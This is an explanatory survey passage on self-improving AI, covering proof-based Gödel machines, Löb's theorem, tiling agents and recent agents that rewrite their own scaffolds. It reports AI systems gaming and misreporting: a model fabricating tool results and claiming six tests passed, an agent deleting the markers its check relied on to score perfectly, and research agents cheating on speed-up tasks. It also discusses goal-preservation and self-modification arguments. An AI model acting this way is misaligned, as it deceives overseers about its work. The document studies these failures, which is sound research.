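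AERA's designers had already rejected the proof-based approach. In *Self-Programming* (2009), Nivel and Thórisson argued that a Gödel machine needs a complete set of axioms for its hardware and operating system, but modern computers are far too complicated for this and change so fast that the axioms would soon be out of date. They concluded that a system should give up provable optimality and learn about its own parts by experiment. For example, it could learn how its sensors normally behave and so detect when one fails.

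The objection is strong but slightly overstated. In the same year, Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a machine-checked proof that the code of a small operating-system kernel, seL4, meets its specification. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof had about 200,000 lines. So proofs about real system software are possible, but they take enormous effort. The seL4 proof also assumed that the compiler and the hardware were correct, and a Gödel machine would need axioms for its hardware too.

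Schmidhuber proposes describing unreliable hardware with probabilities. This covers random faults at a known rate, but not unforeseen design flaws. No published Gödel machine appears to have improved itself on a realistic task. According to Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, practical self-improving systems have replaced proofs with statistical estimates.

### Löb's theorem

Even perfect axioms would leave a difficulty that comes from logic. Let $T$ be a consistent system of axioms that includes basic arithmetic, and let $\Box P$ stand for the statement that $T$ proves $P$. One would expect $T$ to prove $\Box P \to P$ for every $P$, since this says only that whatever $T$ proves is true. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that it cannot:

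$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } (\Box P \to P), \text{ then } T \text{ proves } P$$

So $T$ can prove "if $T$ proves $P$, then $P$" only when it can already prove $P$. If $T$ could prove this for every $P$, it would prove every statement, including false ones such as $0 = 1$.

The proof uses a self-referential sentence $C$, which says "if $T$ proves $C$, then $P$". Assume that $T$ proves $\Box P \to P$.

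1. If $T$ proves $C$, it can also prove that it has done so. Together with what $C$ says, this gives a proof of $P$. $T$ can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves $\Box C \to \Box P$.
2. By the assumption, $T$ therefore proves $\Box C \to P$.
3. But $\Box C \to P$ is just what $C$ says, so $T$ has proved $C$.
4. $T$ can now prove $\Box C$, and by step 2 it proves $P$.

### Why a proof-based agent cannot fully trust its successor

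*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* presents work by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff on agents that approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves. The paper calls this tiling because it produces a repeating pattern. An agent that rewrites itself faces the same question as one that builds a successor, since both hand control to a new program.

LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains that, in a purely logical system, an agent trusts its successor if it can formally prove that the successor's conclusions will be true. Suppose agent A takes an action only if it has proved in a formal system $T$ that the action is safe. A is considering building B, which follows the same rule with the same $T$ but searches for proofs much faster.

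1. A can read B's code and prove that B will take an action $b$ only if $T$ proves that $b$ is safe.
2. A cannot predict which action B will choose. If it could, it would hardly need B.
3. To prove that building B is safe, A therefore needs a general principle: for any action $b$, if $T$ proves that $b$ is safe, then $b$ is safe.
4. By Löb's theorem, $T$ can prove this for a particular $b$ only if it already proves that $b$ is safe.
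5. If $T$ proved the principle for every action, it would also prove that every disastrous action is safe.

So A cannot approve B by this route, even though B has the same standards and applies them better. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle. The obstacle does not show that B is dangerous. A person who believes that $T$ is sound has good reason to trust both agents, but A cannot express that confidence as a theorem of $T$.

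### How far the obstacle affects a Gödel machine

A Gödel machine has to prove that a particular rewrite leads to more utility than carrying on without it, not that the machine itself is reliable in general. Some of these proofs don't involve the question of trust at all. For example, if the rewritten machine will never rewrite itself again, the proof only has to cover the new code's behavior.

The question comes up when the benefit of a rewrite depends on later rewrites. One example from Schmidhuber is doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher, a change he thinks may be easy to justify. But finding proofs sooner helps only if the rewrites they lead to are good. The machine can prove that it won't make a later rewrite without first proving it useful. To conclude from this that the later rewrites will be useful, it seems to need the principle that Löb's theorem rules out.

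The machine might avoid this problem by giving the saved time to the solver. If both versions then found the same proofs at the same times, the effects of later rewrites would roughly cancel out, and the machine would only have to show that extra playing time is useful.

Schmidhuber says that the machine makes its first rewrite only if that rewrite is provably useful for all the later rewrites it affects. He presents this as a strength, since one proof then covers every meta level. But the first proof may also require reasoning about a long series of later proofs.

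In *Problems of Self-Reference in Self-Improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2014), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares examined a simpler design in which one component suggests actions and another accepts them only with a proof. They found that a straightforward version could not justify even obviously safe rewrites, while versions that trusted their own future proofs too readily could justify bad choices. Suppose such an agent must press a button at some point, but may wait if it can prove that the button will get pressed. Each day it reasons that tomorrow's version will also act only on such a proof, concludes that the button will get pressed, and waits, so it never presses the button.

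Fallenstein and Soares argued that these problems matter beyond their own model. Their results suggest that a Gödel machine's most interesting rewrites, the ones that improve its ability to find further rewrites, would be the hardest to justify. The results do not prove that the machine gets stuck, because it uses a different test from their model. Steunebrink also named Löb's theorem as a possible obstacle for his implementation.

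### Ways round the obstacle

The simplest remedy is to give each successor a weaker system of axioms. Let $T_1$ be $T_0$ plus the axiom that everything $T_0$ proves is true, let $T_2$ add the same axiom about $T_1$, and so on. An agent that uses $T_{100}$ can trust a successor that uses $T_{99}$, since Löb's theorem restricts only what a system can prove about itself. But each generation can prove less than its parent, and after 100 replacements the agents reach $T_0$ and cannot approve another successor.

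Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's parametric approach lets every generation keep the same axioms. In a simplified form, the system $T_\kappa$ contains a symbol $\kappa$ for an unspecified whole number, and for every statement $\phi$ about $\kappa$ it has the axiom

$$\text{if } \kappa > 0 \text{ and } T_\kappa \text{ proves } \phi(\kappa), \text{ then } \phi(\kappa - 1)$$

Let $\phi(\kappa)$ mean that nothing goes wrong for the next $\kappa$ steps. Building B takes one step, which A can prove is safe. B will then act only on a proof that nothing goes wrong for $\kappa$ steps, from which the axiom lets A conclude that nothing goes wrong for $\kappa - 1$ steps. Adding the step of building B gives the $\kappa$ steps that A had to prove safe. B can approve its own successor in the same way, and so can every later successor. Löb's theorem does not block this argument because A trusts B's proofs for one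 step fewer than they cover.

This works for goals that the agent can state as "nothing goes wrong for $\kappa$ steps". It works less well for a goal such as eventually pressing a button, and it doesn't specify when an agent should adopt a stronger system of axioms. Yudkowsky acknowledges in the abstract that such technical methods only partially address the "underlying puzzles of rational coherence".

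Another approach doesn't require certainty. An agent might estimate that when its successor is 99% confident that an action is safe, the action is safe about 99% of the time. Löb's theorem doesn't directly apply to such estimates, but small risks accumulate over a long series of changes. If each change has an independent 0.1% chance of being a serious mistake, the chance of making 1,000 changes without a serious mistake is about 37%.

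The best-known theory of this kind is logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that it has not yet proved or disproved, and revises them as it computes. The theory treats each probability as the price of a bet that pays one dollar if the statement is true. The prices must prevent any efficient betting strategy from making unlimited profits while risking a limited amount of money. Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that achieves this.

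Logical inductors come to trust their later selves, in roughly the following sense. If $P_n$ is the probability at stage $n$ and $m$ is a later stage, then

$$P_n\big(\phi \mid P_m(\phi) > p\big) \gtrsim p$$

The inductor's probability for a statement, conditional on its later giving that statement more than 90%, is already at least about 90%. The exact version of this result blurs the threshold slightly, because otherwise a statement could refer to its own probability and contradict it, as the program $D$ did with its forecast.

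The guarantee holds only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that takes, and the algorithm is much too slow to use. The guarantee also concerns what an agent believes, whereas a self-modifying agent has to choose how to change itself. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) work on that gap in *Understanding Trust*. They credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle does not apply to probabilistic agents, but point out that he did not show that such agents preserve their properties. They sketch basic results showing this for agents that maximise expected utility, under several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it made its observations.

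A designer can also avoid part of the problem by putting the proof checker in a protected core and programming the system to act on whatever the checker accepts. The system then never has to approve a new checker. The designer has decided to trust the axioms, and the system cannot improve the protected core.

### No procedure can judge every change

The Löbian obstacle concerns an agent's trust in its own proofs. Any program that evaluates changes also faces a separate limit on deciding which ones are improvements.

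Suppose someone had a procedure that could compare any two draughts programs and always say correctly whether the second would win a larger share of its games in the long run. Take any program $q$ that needs no input, and an ordinary draughts program $p$. Now build a modified program $p'$ that works like this:

1. It plays exactly as $p$ does, but runs one step of $q$ after every game.
2. If $q$ ever finishes, $p'$ switches permanently to a strategy that wins more often.

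If $q$ finishes, $p'$ does better than $p$ in the long run. If $q$ runs forever, the two programs play identically. The procedure could therefore compare $p'$ with $p$ to determine whether any given $q$ finishes, which would solve the halting problem. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that, so the procedure cannot exist.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang prove a more general version. They assume that a program's performance depends only on the function it computes, and they set a performance target that some programs meet and others do not. Meeting the target is then a non-trivial property of the function a program computes, and by Rice's theorem no procedure can decide such a property for all programs. An evaluator that always gives an answer must therefore accept some changes that are not improvements or reject some that are.

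The result relies on an unlimited future. If the draughts program will play only a million games, a computer can run $q$ for a million steps and see whether it finishes in time. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang avoid the problem in their own design by judging a program only on a simulation of at most $T$ steps. Such an evaluator can always reach a decision, but it will miss a fault that first appears at step $T+1$. Schmidhuber had similarly defended the Gödel machine on the grounds that it deals with a limited number of events in a limited lifetime.

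### Many particular changes are easy to verify

The halting argument shows that every evaluator fails on some changes, but any particular change may still be easy to judge. The changes a programmer would want rarely depend on whether some unrelated program finishes.

Suppose the draughts program could replace its routine for counting one side's pieces with a new one. English draughts uses 32 squares, and each either holds one of those pieces or doesn't, so there are $2^{32}$ possible inputs, or about 4.3 billion. At 100 million comparisons per second, the program could check in 43 seconds that the two routines give the same answer on every input. If the new routine is also faster on every input, the change is an improvement for any program that can use the extra time.

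Proofs can cover far more cases than a computer could check one by one. A simple draughts program looks ahead by examining every sequence of moves to a certain depth. Alpha–beta pruning skips sequences that cannot affect the choice, and mathematicians have proved that it always finds a move of the same value as the full search does. With eight moves available at each turn and a search ten moves deep, the full search examines about a billion final positions, while alpha–beta examines 65,535 in the best case.

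A system can use such proofs safely without being able to judge every change. It can search for a proof for a fixed time, accept the change if it finds one, and reject it otherwise. If its axioms are true, it will never accept a change that makes things worse. It will reject some good changes, including many versions of $p'$, but that may be tolerable.

Both of these changes make the program do the same thing with less work. But whether a new rule for assigning credit helps may depend on how the program's opponents play. Without some facts about those opponents, the program cannot prove from its own code that the rule is an improvement.

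### Rethinking old information and getting new information

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) formalizes the difference between revising a system by computing from sources it already has and giving it a new one. Let $A$ be the sources of answers a system can consult, and let $\mathcal{C}(A)$ be all the yes-or-no tasks that some program with access to $A$ could solve. Lu proves that even if the system revises its solver, its evaluator and its method of improvement by computing from $A$, every task it can solve will still belong to $\mathcal{C}(A)$. A new outside source $E$ can enlarge the class to at most $\mathcal{C}(A \oplus E)$, where $A \oplus E$ means access to both.

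The theorem leaves room for large self-improvements because $\mathcal{C}(A)$ ignores time and memory. A change that makes a program a billion times faster can leave the class the same. In 2007, Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues announced that they had solved draughts by computer, proving that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. A program with enough computing power could in principle find a perfect strategy from the rules alone, but it could not work out from them which mistakes a particular opponent tends to make.

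A learner may also lack the information to select the right program, even when that program is in its class. In one of Lu's examples, a teacher uses a hidden rule to label numbers 0 or 1. The rule adds up some subset of a number's last three binary digits and gives 0 if the sum is even and 1 if it is odd. The learner knows the form of the rule but not which digits are in the subset.

| Number | Last three binary digits | Label if the last two digits count | Label if only the first of the three counts |
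|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 011 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 101 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 110 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 001 | 1 | 0 |

If the learner asks about 3, 5 and 6, both rules fit all the answers, so better analysis of those answers cannot determine the label of 1. A learner that was better at choosing questions could have noticed that the answer for 6 follows from the answers for 3 and 5, and asked about 1 instead. The three answers would then have determined the rule for every number.

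In Lu's experiments, learners with 12 unknown digits had to adapt when different inputs became common. A learner that kept revising how it chose questions could be certain of the answers to 50% of inputs on average before it finished, compared with 9% for one that kept its old method. But both still needed 12 answers from the teacher to be certain of everything. A simple rule that chose the most useful next question did better than the self-revising learner and used less computation.

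A learner may also find it hard to tell when it has learned enough to do without the teacher. In the example, it knows that the rule depends on three digits, so it can tell when the answers it has determine the whole rule. Lu proves, by another reduction from the halting problem, that no general procedure can extract this kind of knowledge from arbitrary program code. Without such knowledge, a learner can only estimate its error. In one set of 600 trials, a stopping rule dismissed the teacher once the learner's predictions stopped changing. In 193 of those trials, the error rate was still above the 2% target at that point.

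## Agents that rewrite their own code and test the result

A learner that cannot prove a change is an improvement can still try it and measure the result. Since 2023, several groups have built agents that do this with their own code. Each agent consists of a foundation model, such as a large language model, and a scaffold, the ordinary code that gives the model its instructions, tools and memory. The agent edits the scaffold but not the model's weights.

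### The common loop

Most of these systems repeat four steps:

1. A rule picks one version of the agent.
2. The foundation model reads that version's scaffold, usually along with records of tasks it failed, and proposes an edit.
3. The system runs the edited version on test tasks and scores it.
4. The system keeps or discards the new version, depending on the result.

Suppose a draughts agent prompts a language model for a move and plays whatever it returns. After reading the records of lost games, the model might find that it often proposed illegal moves and add a routine to the agent's code that lists the legal moves before each choice. The agent then plays better, although the model's knowledge of draughts hasn't changed.

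In an early example, the Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), Eric Zelikman and colleagues (2023) applied a code-improving program to its own code. The best-known later system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, is named after Schmidhuber's proof-based design but uses tests instead of proofs. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that it is infeasible to prove that even simple edits are beneficial. For example, a new testing tool might help an agent built on one model but confuse an agent built on another.

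### An archive of agents

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with a single coding agent that has two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. In each of 80 iterations, a model with a fixed, handwritten prompt reads a record of one of the agent's attempts at a task and describes one feature meant to improve the agent's coding. The agent then adds that feature to its own code, as it would to any other software project.

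The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. A worse agent may contain part of a good idea that a later edit can complete. The archive also protects against bad edits, since the system can always go back to an older version.

The rule for choosing parents favours agents that score well and have few children. In *Hyperagents*, a follow-up that Jenny Zhang also led, Zhang and colleagues write out a similar rule. Each agent gets a weight

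$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-\bar\alpha)}} \times \frac{1}{1+n}$$

where $\alpha$ is its score, $\bar\alpha$ is the average of the three best scores in the archive, and $n$ is the number of its children that run. An agent's chance of becoming the next parent is proportional to its weight. In an archive of four agents, the numbers might look like this:

| Score | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
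|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.146 | 16% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.500 | 56% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.134 | 15% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.119 | 13% |

The best agent has already been selected four times, so the rule usually picks the second best. Even the worst agent can still be selected.

Testing takes most of the effort, so the system tests in stages. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bugs in real Python projects, each agent first tries 10 tasks. Agents that pass this stage try 50 more, and only those that look like the best so far are tested on 200 in total.

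### What the Darwin Gödel Machine gained

The second benchmark, Polyglot, has shorter tasks in several programming languages. The table compares the first agent with the best one the search found, including tests on a benchmark or with a model that the search did not use.

| Test | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
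| Polyglot, full benchmark | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Agent from the SWE-bench search, tested on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Agent from the Polyglot search, tested on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| SWE-bench agent, model changed to o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench agent, model changed to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

Part of the Polyglot gain disappeared on the full benchmark. Some drop is likely whenever a search picks the highest of many noisy scores. For example, if 20 agents would each solve 30% of tasks in the long run, the best score among them on a 50-task test would typically be about 42% by chance.

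Most of the gain was real, though. The agent from the SWE-bench search did almost as well on Polyglot as the agent from the Polyglot search, which suggests that its improvements help with coding in general. These improvements included a tool that replaces specific text instead of the whole file, and a routine that makes several attempts at a task and uses a model to pick the best. No person suggested these ideas, although human engineers would recognise both.

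Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with parts removed. When the first agent made all the edits, scores rose early and then levelled off. When the system kept only the latest working agent instead of an archive, it made very little progress, because one bad edit held back everything after it. The first comparison matters more for self-application because it suggests that agents that had become better at coding also became better at editing themselves.

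The SWE-bench scores call for some caution. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that SWE-bench Verified was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. In its audit of 138 problems that models often failed, at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. Models had also seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Epoch AI, a research institute, rated the benchmark as flawed on its page *SWE-bench Verified* in September 2026. The first and best agents used the same model and faced the same tests, so faulty tests are unlikely to explain a rise of 30 points. But part of the rise might come from a better scaffold helping the model reproduce solutions it had already seen. The gains on Polyglot are more reassuring because Zhang and colleagues think its tasks are less likely to be in the training data.

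### Removing the evidence instead of the fault

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to fix one fault. When its input became very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote a tool call and a made-up result as plain text instead of running the tool. In one case it reported that six software tests had passed when it had run none.

To detect this, the researchers had the scaffold put special markers around every real tool call in the agent's log. If the markers turned up in the model's own text, the model must have been imitating a tool call. An agent earned up to one point for avoiding such imitations. If it had none, it could earn up to one more point for using tools in every call to the model.

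One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 through legitimate changes, such as removing invented tool results from the output. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two edits in its lineage. It had deleted the code that wrote the markers the check looked for, despite instructions not to change them. The check then found nothing, even though the model could still invent tool calls.

Zhang and colleagues hid the checking functions from the agent while it edited itself, and found that this sort of cheating was more common when the functions were visible. Hiding them was not enough to prevent it, because the check relied on markers that the agent's own code produced, so an evaluator's inputs need protection as well as its code.

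### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine is built on the assumption that an agent with a good score will have good descendants. In 2025 Wenyi Wang and colleagues at KAUST, a university in Saudi Arabia, argued that an agent's score is often a poor guide to how well its descendants will do. An edit might raise an agent's score but leave its code so tangled that later edits break it. Another might add detailed error logs, which don't solve any tasks but make the next fault easier to find.

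Two ancestors of the Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench agent, from iterations 4 and 56, scored worse than their parents. A system that kept only improvements would have discarded both.

Wang's group built the Huxley–Gödel Machine to choose parents by their descendants' results instead. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), which surveys this line of work, explains that the measure pools results across an agent's whole clade, a biologist's term for an ancestor and all its descendants. Suppose two agents and their descendants have each tried 60 tasks:

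| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks the agent solved | 30 of 60 | 24 of 60 |
| Tasks its three descendants solved | 60 of 180 | 99 of 180 |
| Success rate of the clade | 37.5% | 51.3% |

Agent A has the better score, but agent B is the better parent.

Early on, most clades contain few results. The system therefore draws a random success rate for each clade from the range its results make plausible, and extends the clade with the highest draw. A clade with few results has a wide range, so it sometimes gets the highest draw and is extended even if those results were poor.

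The success-story algorithm also evaluates a change by what follows it, but only within a single history. The clade measure compares many branches on the same benchmark, so a lucky run is less of a problem.

Wang and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, a system with access to the true value of this measure could act as a Gödel machine would. The result makes sense because the proof a Gödel machine searches for already accounts for the value of later rewrites. In practice the system has only estimates, and it must produce and test descendants to get them.

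*Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) tries to improve the edits. Earlier systems usually base an edit on one agent's failure at one task, which may not be representative of the agent's weaknesses. The newer system also compares one agent's attempts at several tasks, or two agents' attempts at the same task.

### Making the editing procedure editable

*Hyperagents* combines the task agent and the meta agent, which makes the edits, into a single program that can rewrite either part. The system therefore does not need a coding benchmark to get better at editing itself.

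The first version is very simple. Its task agent makes a single call to a model, and its meta agent's main instruction is to modify any part of the codebase. The meta agent can look through the archive and past results, and decides for itself what to change.

The new system raised the score on the full Polyglot benchmark from 8.4% to 26.7%. The gain is similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's, although the new system was not designed specifically for coding. The researchers then ran it on two other tasks together: predicting whether a machine-learning conference had accepted a paper, and writing a reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. The robot had to walk forwards during the search and raise its body as high as possible in the final test. The table gives median test scores from five runs.

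| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents, first meta agent makes all edits | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents, complete | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The original Darwin Gödel Machine failed because its fixed prompt was written for improving coding tools. After people rewrote that prompt for the new tasks, the adapted system did nearly as well as the complete new system, and the difference was not statistically significant. The new system therefore did work that people would otherwise have had to do. It also tended to find a better solution for the robot, as its reward functions nearly always taught the robot to jump, while those of the adapted system often taught it only to stand tall.

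Progress on paper review looks larger than it was because the first agent started from zero. Zhang and colleagues point out that it scored zero because it did not give its answers in the required format. Random guessing in the right format would score about 0.5, because there are two possible answers. Much of the rise to 0.710 may therefore have come from learning the format, and the rest from better judgement of papers.

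The comparison with a fixed meta agent has the same weakness, because the first meta agent usually failed to fix the format in 100 iterations and so was easy to beat. The robot scores are more informative, because the fixed meta agent made progress there but still scored well below the complete system.

### What carried over to grading mathematics

A better test of self-improvement is whether a meta agent that has improved on some tasks can improve agents for a new task. The researchers gave hyperagents from the earlier runs 50 iterations to produce a good grader of math-olympiad solutions. They measured the gain in test accuracy from the starting task agent to the best one produced. They kept the meta agent fixed during these iterations, so the result reflects only what it had learned before.

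To find out which half of a hyperagent mattered, they also transferred each half separately:

| Transferred from earlier runs | Median gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Neither half | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.130 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.0 to 0.560 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

The meta agent accounted for nearly all the benefit. Meta agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine gave no benefit, which suggests that that system's earlier gains depended on the adaptation.

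The transferred hyperagents initially scored 0.0 at grading, the same as the first agent. Agents with identical scores thus had very different descendants, as Wang and colleagues would have predicted. The researchers had chosen which hyperagents to transfer by how much their descendants had improved.

The meta agents had mainly acquired good working habits. They kept a table of scores across versions and a file of notes about what had worked. In one run, they noted that version 55 judged papers most accurately but was too harsh, and that version 66 was too lenient, accepting 94% of papers. The next edit therefore set explicit conditions for rejection. Keeping such records helps with almost any task, which probably explains why the habits transferred so well.

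The initial grader also scored zero because of its output format, so some of the 0.63 gain again comes from fixing that. The transferred hyperagent's advantage shrank over time. When the system could edit everything and had 200 iterations, it reached 0.640 starting from the transferred hyperagent and 0.610 starting from the original one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The acquired habits seem to have sped up progress without clearly raising the final score.

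The system had less room for improvement when it started from a good grader made by people. It raised the grader's accuracy from 56.1% to 60.1% on the full benchmark, mainly by making it give partial credit more often where human graders had done so.

Zhang and colleagues caution that none of this establishes self-accelerating improvement. Scores levelled off within a few hundred iterations, and the researchers suggest this may be because the tasks and evaluation were fixed.

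### Rewriting a research agent

The systems described so far mostly improve coding agents or graders. AIDE², from the company Weco AI, improves an agent that does machine-learning research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent improves a piece of code, such as a script that trains a model, until it has used up a fixed budget. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's scaffold and tests the result on a set of such tasks.

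The inner agent is given only public scores while it works. The outer loop scores it on private data that the inner agent is never shown, and accepts a rewrite only if its average private score beats the best so far. This is close to the separate validation test that Wang, Dorchen and Jin proposed for self-changing learners. The private test mattered in practice, because about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a score had beaten the best agent on public scores.

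In eight days the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. Its private score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, exceeding the 0.749 scored by a research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites. The accepted rewrites in the main run added only about 0.011 each on average, and Srikanth and colleagues treat differences of up to 0.007 as noise, so one or two of the seven may have been accepted by chance.

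Gains on the tasks used for selection would prove little by themselves, so the researchers tested the agents on four other benchmarks. The table shows the results, with standard errors, for the starting agent, the agents accepted at steps 47 and 85, and the agent that people developed.

| Benchmark | Start | Step 47 | Step 85 | Made by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming-contest optimisation | 1536 ± 33 | 1713 ± 26 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
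| Machine-learning competitions | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| Research codebases (%) | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
| Weather forecasting | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The gains carried over to all four benchmarks. Compared with the agent made by people, the final one was much better at contest problems and about equal on research codebases. Weather forecasting was the only type of problem missing from the selection tasks. Both rewritten agents found the same kind of solution there in all three attempts, while the other two agents found a comparable one at most once, which is impressive but covers only one task. Weco also makes the human-designed agent used as the baseline, although that agent scored higher than six independent ones on the research codebases.

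The final agent differs from the original in how it searches and what history it keeps. The original always built on its best solution so far and gave the model a full history that grew with every step. The final agent switches between five general strategies, some cautious and some aggressive, and keeps only a short summary of recent attempts. On two benchmarks, the shorter history made its prompts about 50 times shorter by the end, which left more of the budget for trying solutions.

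A better scaffold may matter less when the model is stronger. With Claude Fable 5, the new scaffold still helped on contest problems, but its advantage on machine-learning competitions was within one standard error.

The rewritten agents also cheated less. The researchers asked them to speed up small programs for graphics processors, then checked whether the speed-up remained when the programs ran inside a real training job. They counted a case as cheating if less than half of the measured speed-up remained or the program crashed. The rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 32% for the final one, compared with 39% for the agent made by people. There were only 38 cases, so the last two rates differ by just three cases. The fall from the starting agent is larger, but the experiment doesn't show which rewrite caused it. One possible cause is a reminder in the final agent's prompts that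 private data will decide its score.

Not every change in the final agent was useful. One rule was meant to stop it from choosing a solution that had scored well by luck, but when the researchers replayed the test runs, they found that the rule had never changed a choice. Another change added a patch to the agent's code for a bug in one task's evaluation, where a single failed test case had crashed the scoring of all the others. Srikanth and colleagues note that the system fixed the broken test when it could have exploited it. The patch may also account for some of the rise in the private score, since failures on that task then lowered the score less. The results on the other four benchmarks do not depend on the patch.

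### What each system can change

All these systems edit some of their own code, but they differ in which parts people keep fixed.

| System | What edits can change | Model weights | Evaluator | Choice of parents | Task set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The coding agent's tools, prompts and workflow | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Huxley–Gödel Machine | The coding agent's scaffold | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed, based on descendants | Fixed |
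| Hyperagents | The task agent and the meta agent | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed, except in one side experiment | Fixed |
| AIDE² | The research agent's search, memory and prompts | Fixed | Fixed, apart from the patch to one task's scoring | Fixed: always the best so far | Fixed |

A side experiment with Hyperagents also let the system rewrite its rule for choosing parents, which initially picked them at random. In every run, the system soon arrived at a version of a well-known method that balances good scores against untried options. The average test score was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the editable rule and 0.532 with the human-written rule. The differences are not statistically significant, but they give no reason to think that the system chose parents better than the human-written rule did.

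In his theory of self-improving agents, Lu counts the Darwin Gödel Machine's code and archive as its own changeable state, and the model and evaluation results as outside resources. This puts the most capable part of the system, the model, outside the part that changes. The frozen model does most of the reasoning when an agent works out from a log why it failed. Changes to the agent's code can give the model better notes and more attempts, but they cannot improve the model's own ability to reason. SEAL does change a model's weights, but its training procedure is fixed.

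These systems still apply learning to themselves to a real extent. They learn by proposing changes, testing them and choosing among the results. The Darwin Gödel Machine gets better at carrying out proposed changes. Hyperagents goes furthest, because it can rewrite the whole procedure for proposing changes, and in the mathematics test the rewritten procedure worked better on a new task. This is a limited case of level three in the levels of self-programming that Thórisson and colleagues describe. The designers still control the testing and choosing.

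AIDE² is a less clear case of recursive self-improvement than its description suggests. The research agent's way of learning from its attempts changes a great deal, but the changes are made by a fixed agent that people built and that uses a more capable model. This is closer to meta-learning with a fixed outer loop, except that the outer loop writes code instead of adjusting numbers.

Srikanth and colleagues had the research agent take over the outer loop. They call this an ignition test because improvement could speed up only if a rewritten agent were better at rewriting than the agent that produced it. They had the agent from step 47 improve a copy of itself, and compared it with the human-made agent improving the same copy. Each had three runs of 50 steps. The average final scores were 0.780 and 0.782. The rewritten agent got near its final score after about 20 steps and the other after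 about 40, but three runs each are too few to tell whether that difference is real. A firmer answer would need more runs and a full set of outside tests for every final agent, which they say would be prohibitively expensive.

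## Keeping goals and the ability to learn through self-change

The agents that rewrote their own code could do little lasting harm to themselves, because people kept the evaluator fixed and could go back to an earlier version. A system that keeps changing itself without such help can lose its goal or its ability to learn from evidence that it is wrong, and either loss can happen without the other. A draughts program might still try to win but stop learning from its defeats, or learn as fast as ever while trying to capture pieces instead of winning.

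### Why an agent would protect its goal

In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system will tend to protect its goals. An agent is more likely to achieve a goal if its future versions still pursue it. It can foresee this when it considers giving up the goal, so it will usually decide against the change.

In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Bill Hibbard modeled an agent that changes itself only if the change strictly increases the value it expects. He proved that such an agent will not change its utility function.

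*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) showed that the argument works for some agents and fails for others. In the paper's model, an agent can change its utility function or its policy at every step. A policy specifies a response to every possible history, so a program that plays better after practice has not changed its policy in this sense.

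What the agent does depends on how it calculates the value of a choice:

- A hedonistic agent scores the future by the utility function it will have then.
- An ignorant agent scores the future by its present utility function, but expects to go on acting by its present policy whatever it changes.
- A realistic agent scores the future by its present utility function and predicts how its changed self would really act.

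For the realistic agent, the value of a choice at time $t$ is

$$Q^{\text{re}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, u_t(h_k)\right]$$

where $h_k$ is the history up to time $k$, $u_t$ is the present utility function, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later utility less weight. The expectation covers the actions that the agent's future versions would take. The hedonistic agent replaces $u_t$ with $u_{k+1}$, the function it will have by then.

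Suppose the draughts program expects to score 0.7 on its current goal of winning if it keeps that goal. If it instead rewrote the goal so that every outcome scored 1.0, it would stop trying to win and would score only 0.1 on the old goal.

| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of rewriting it | Choice | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
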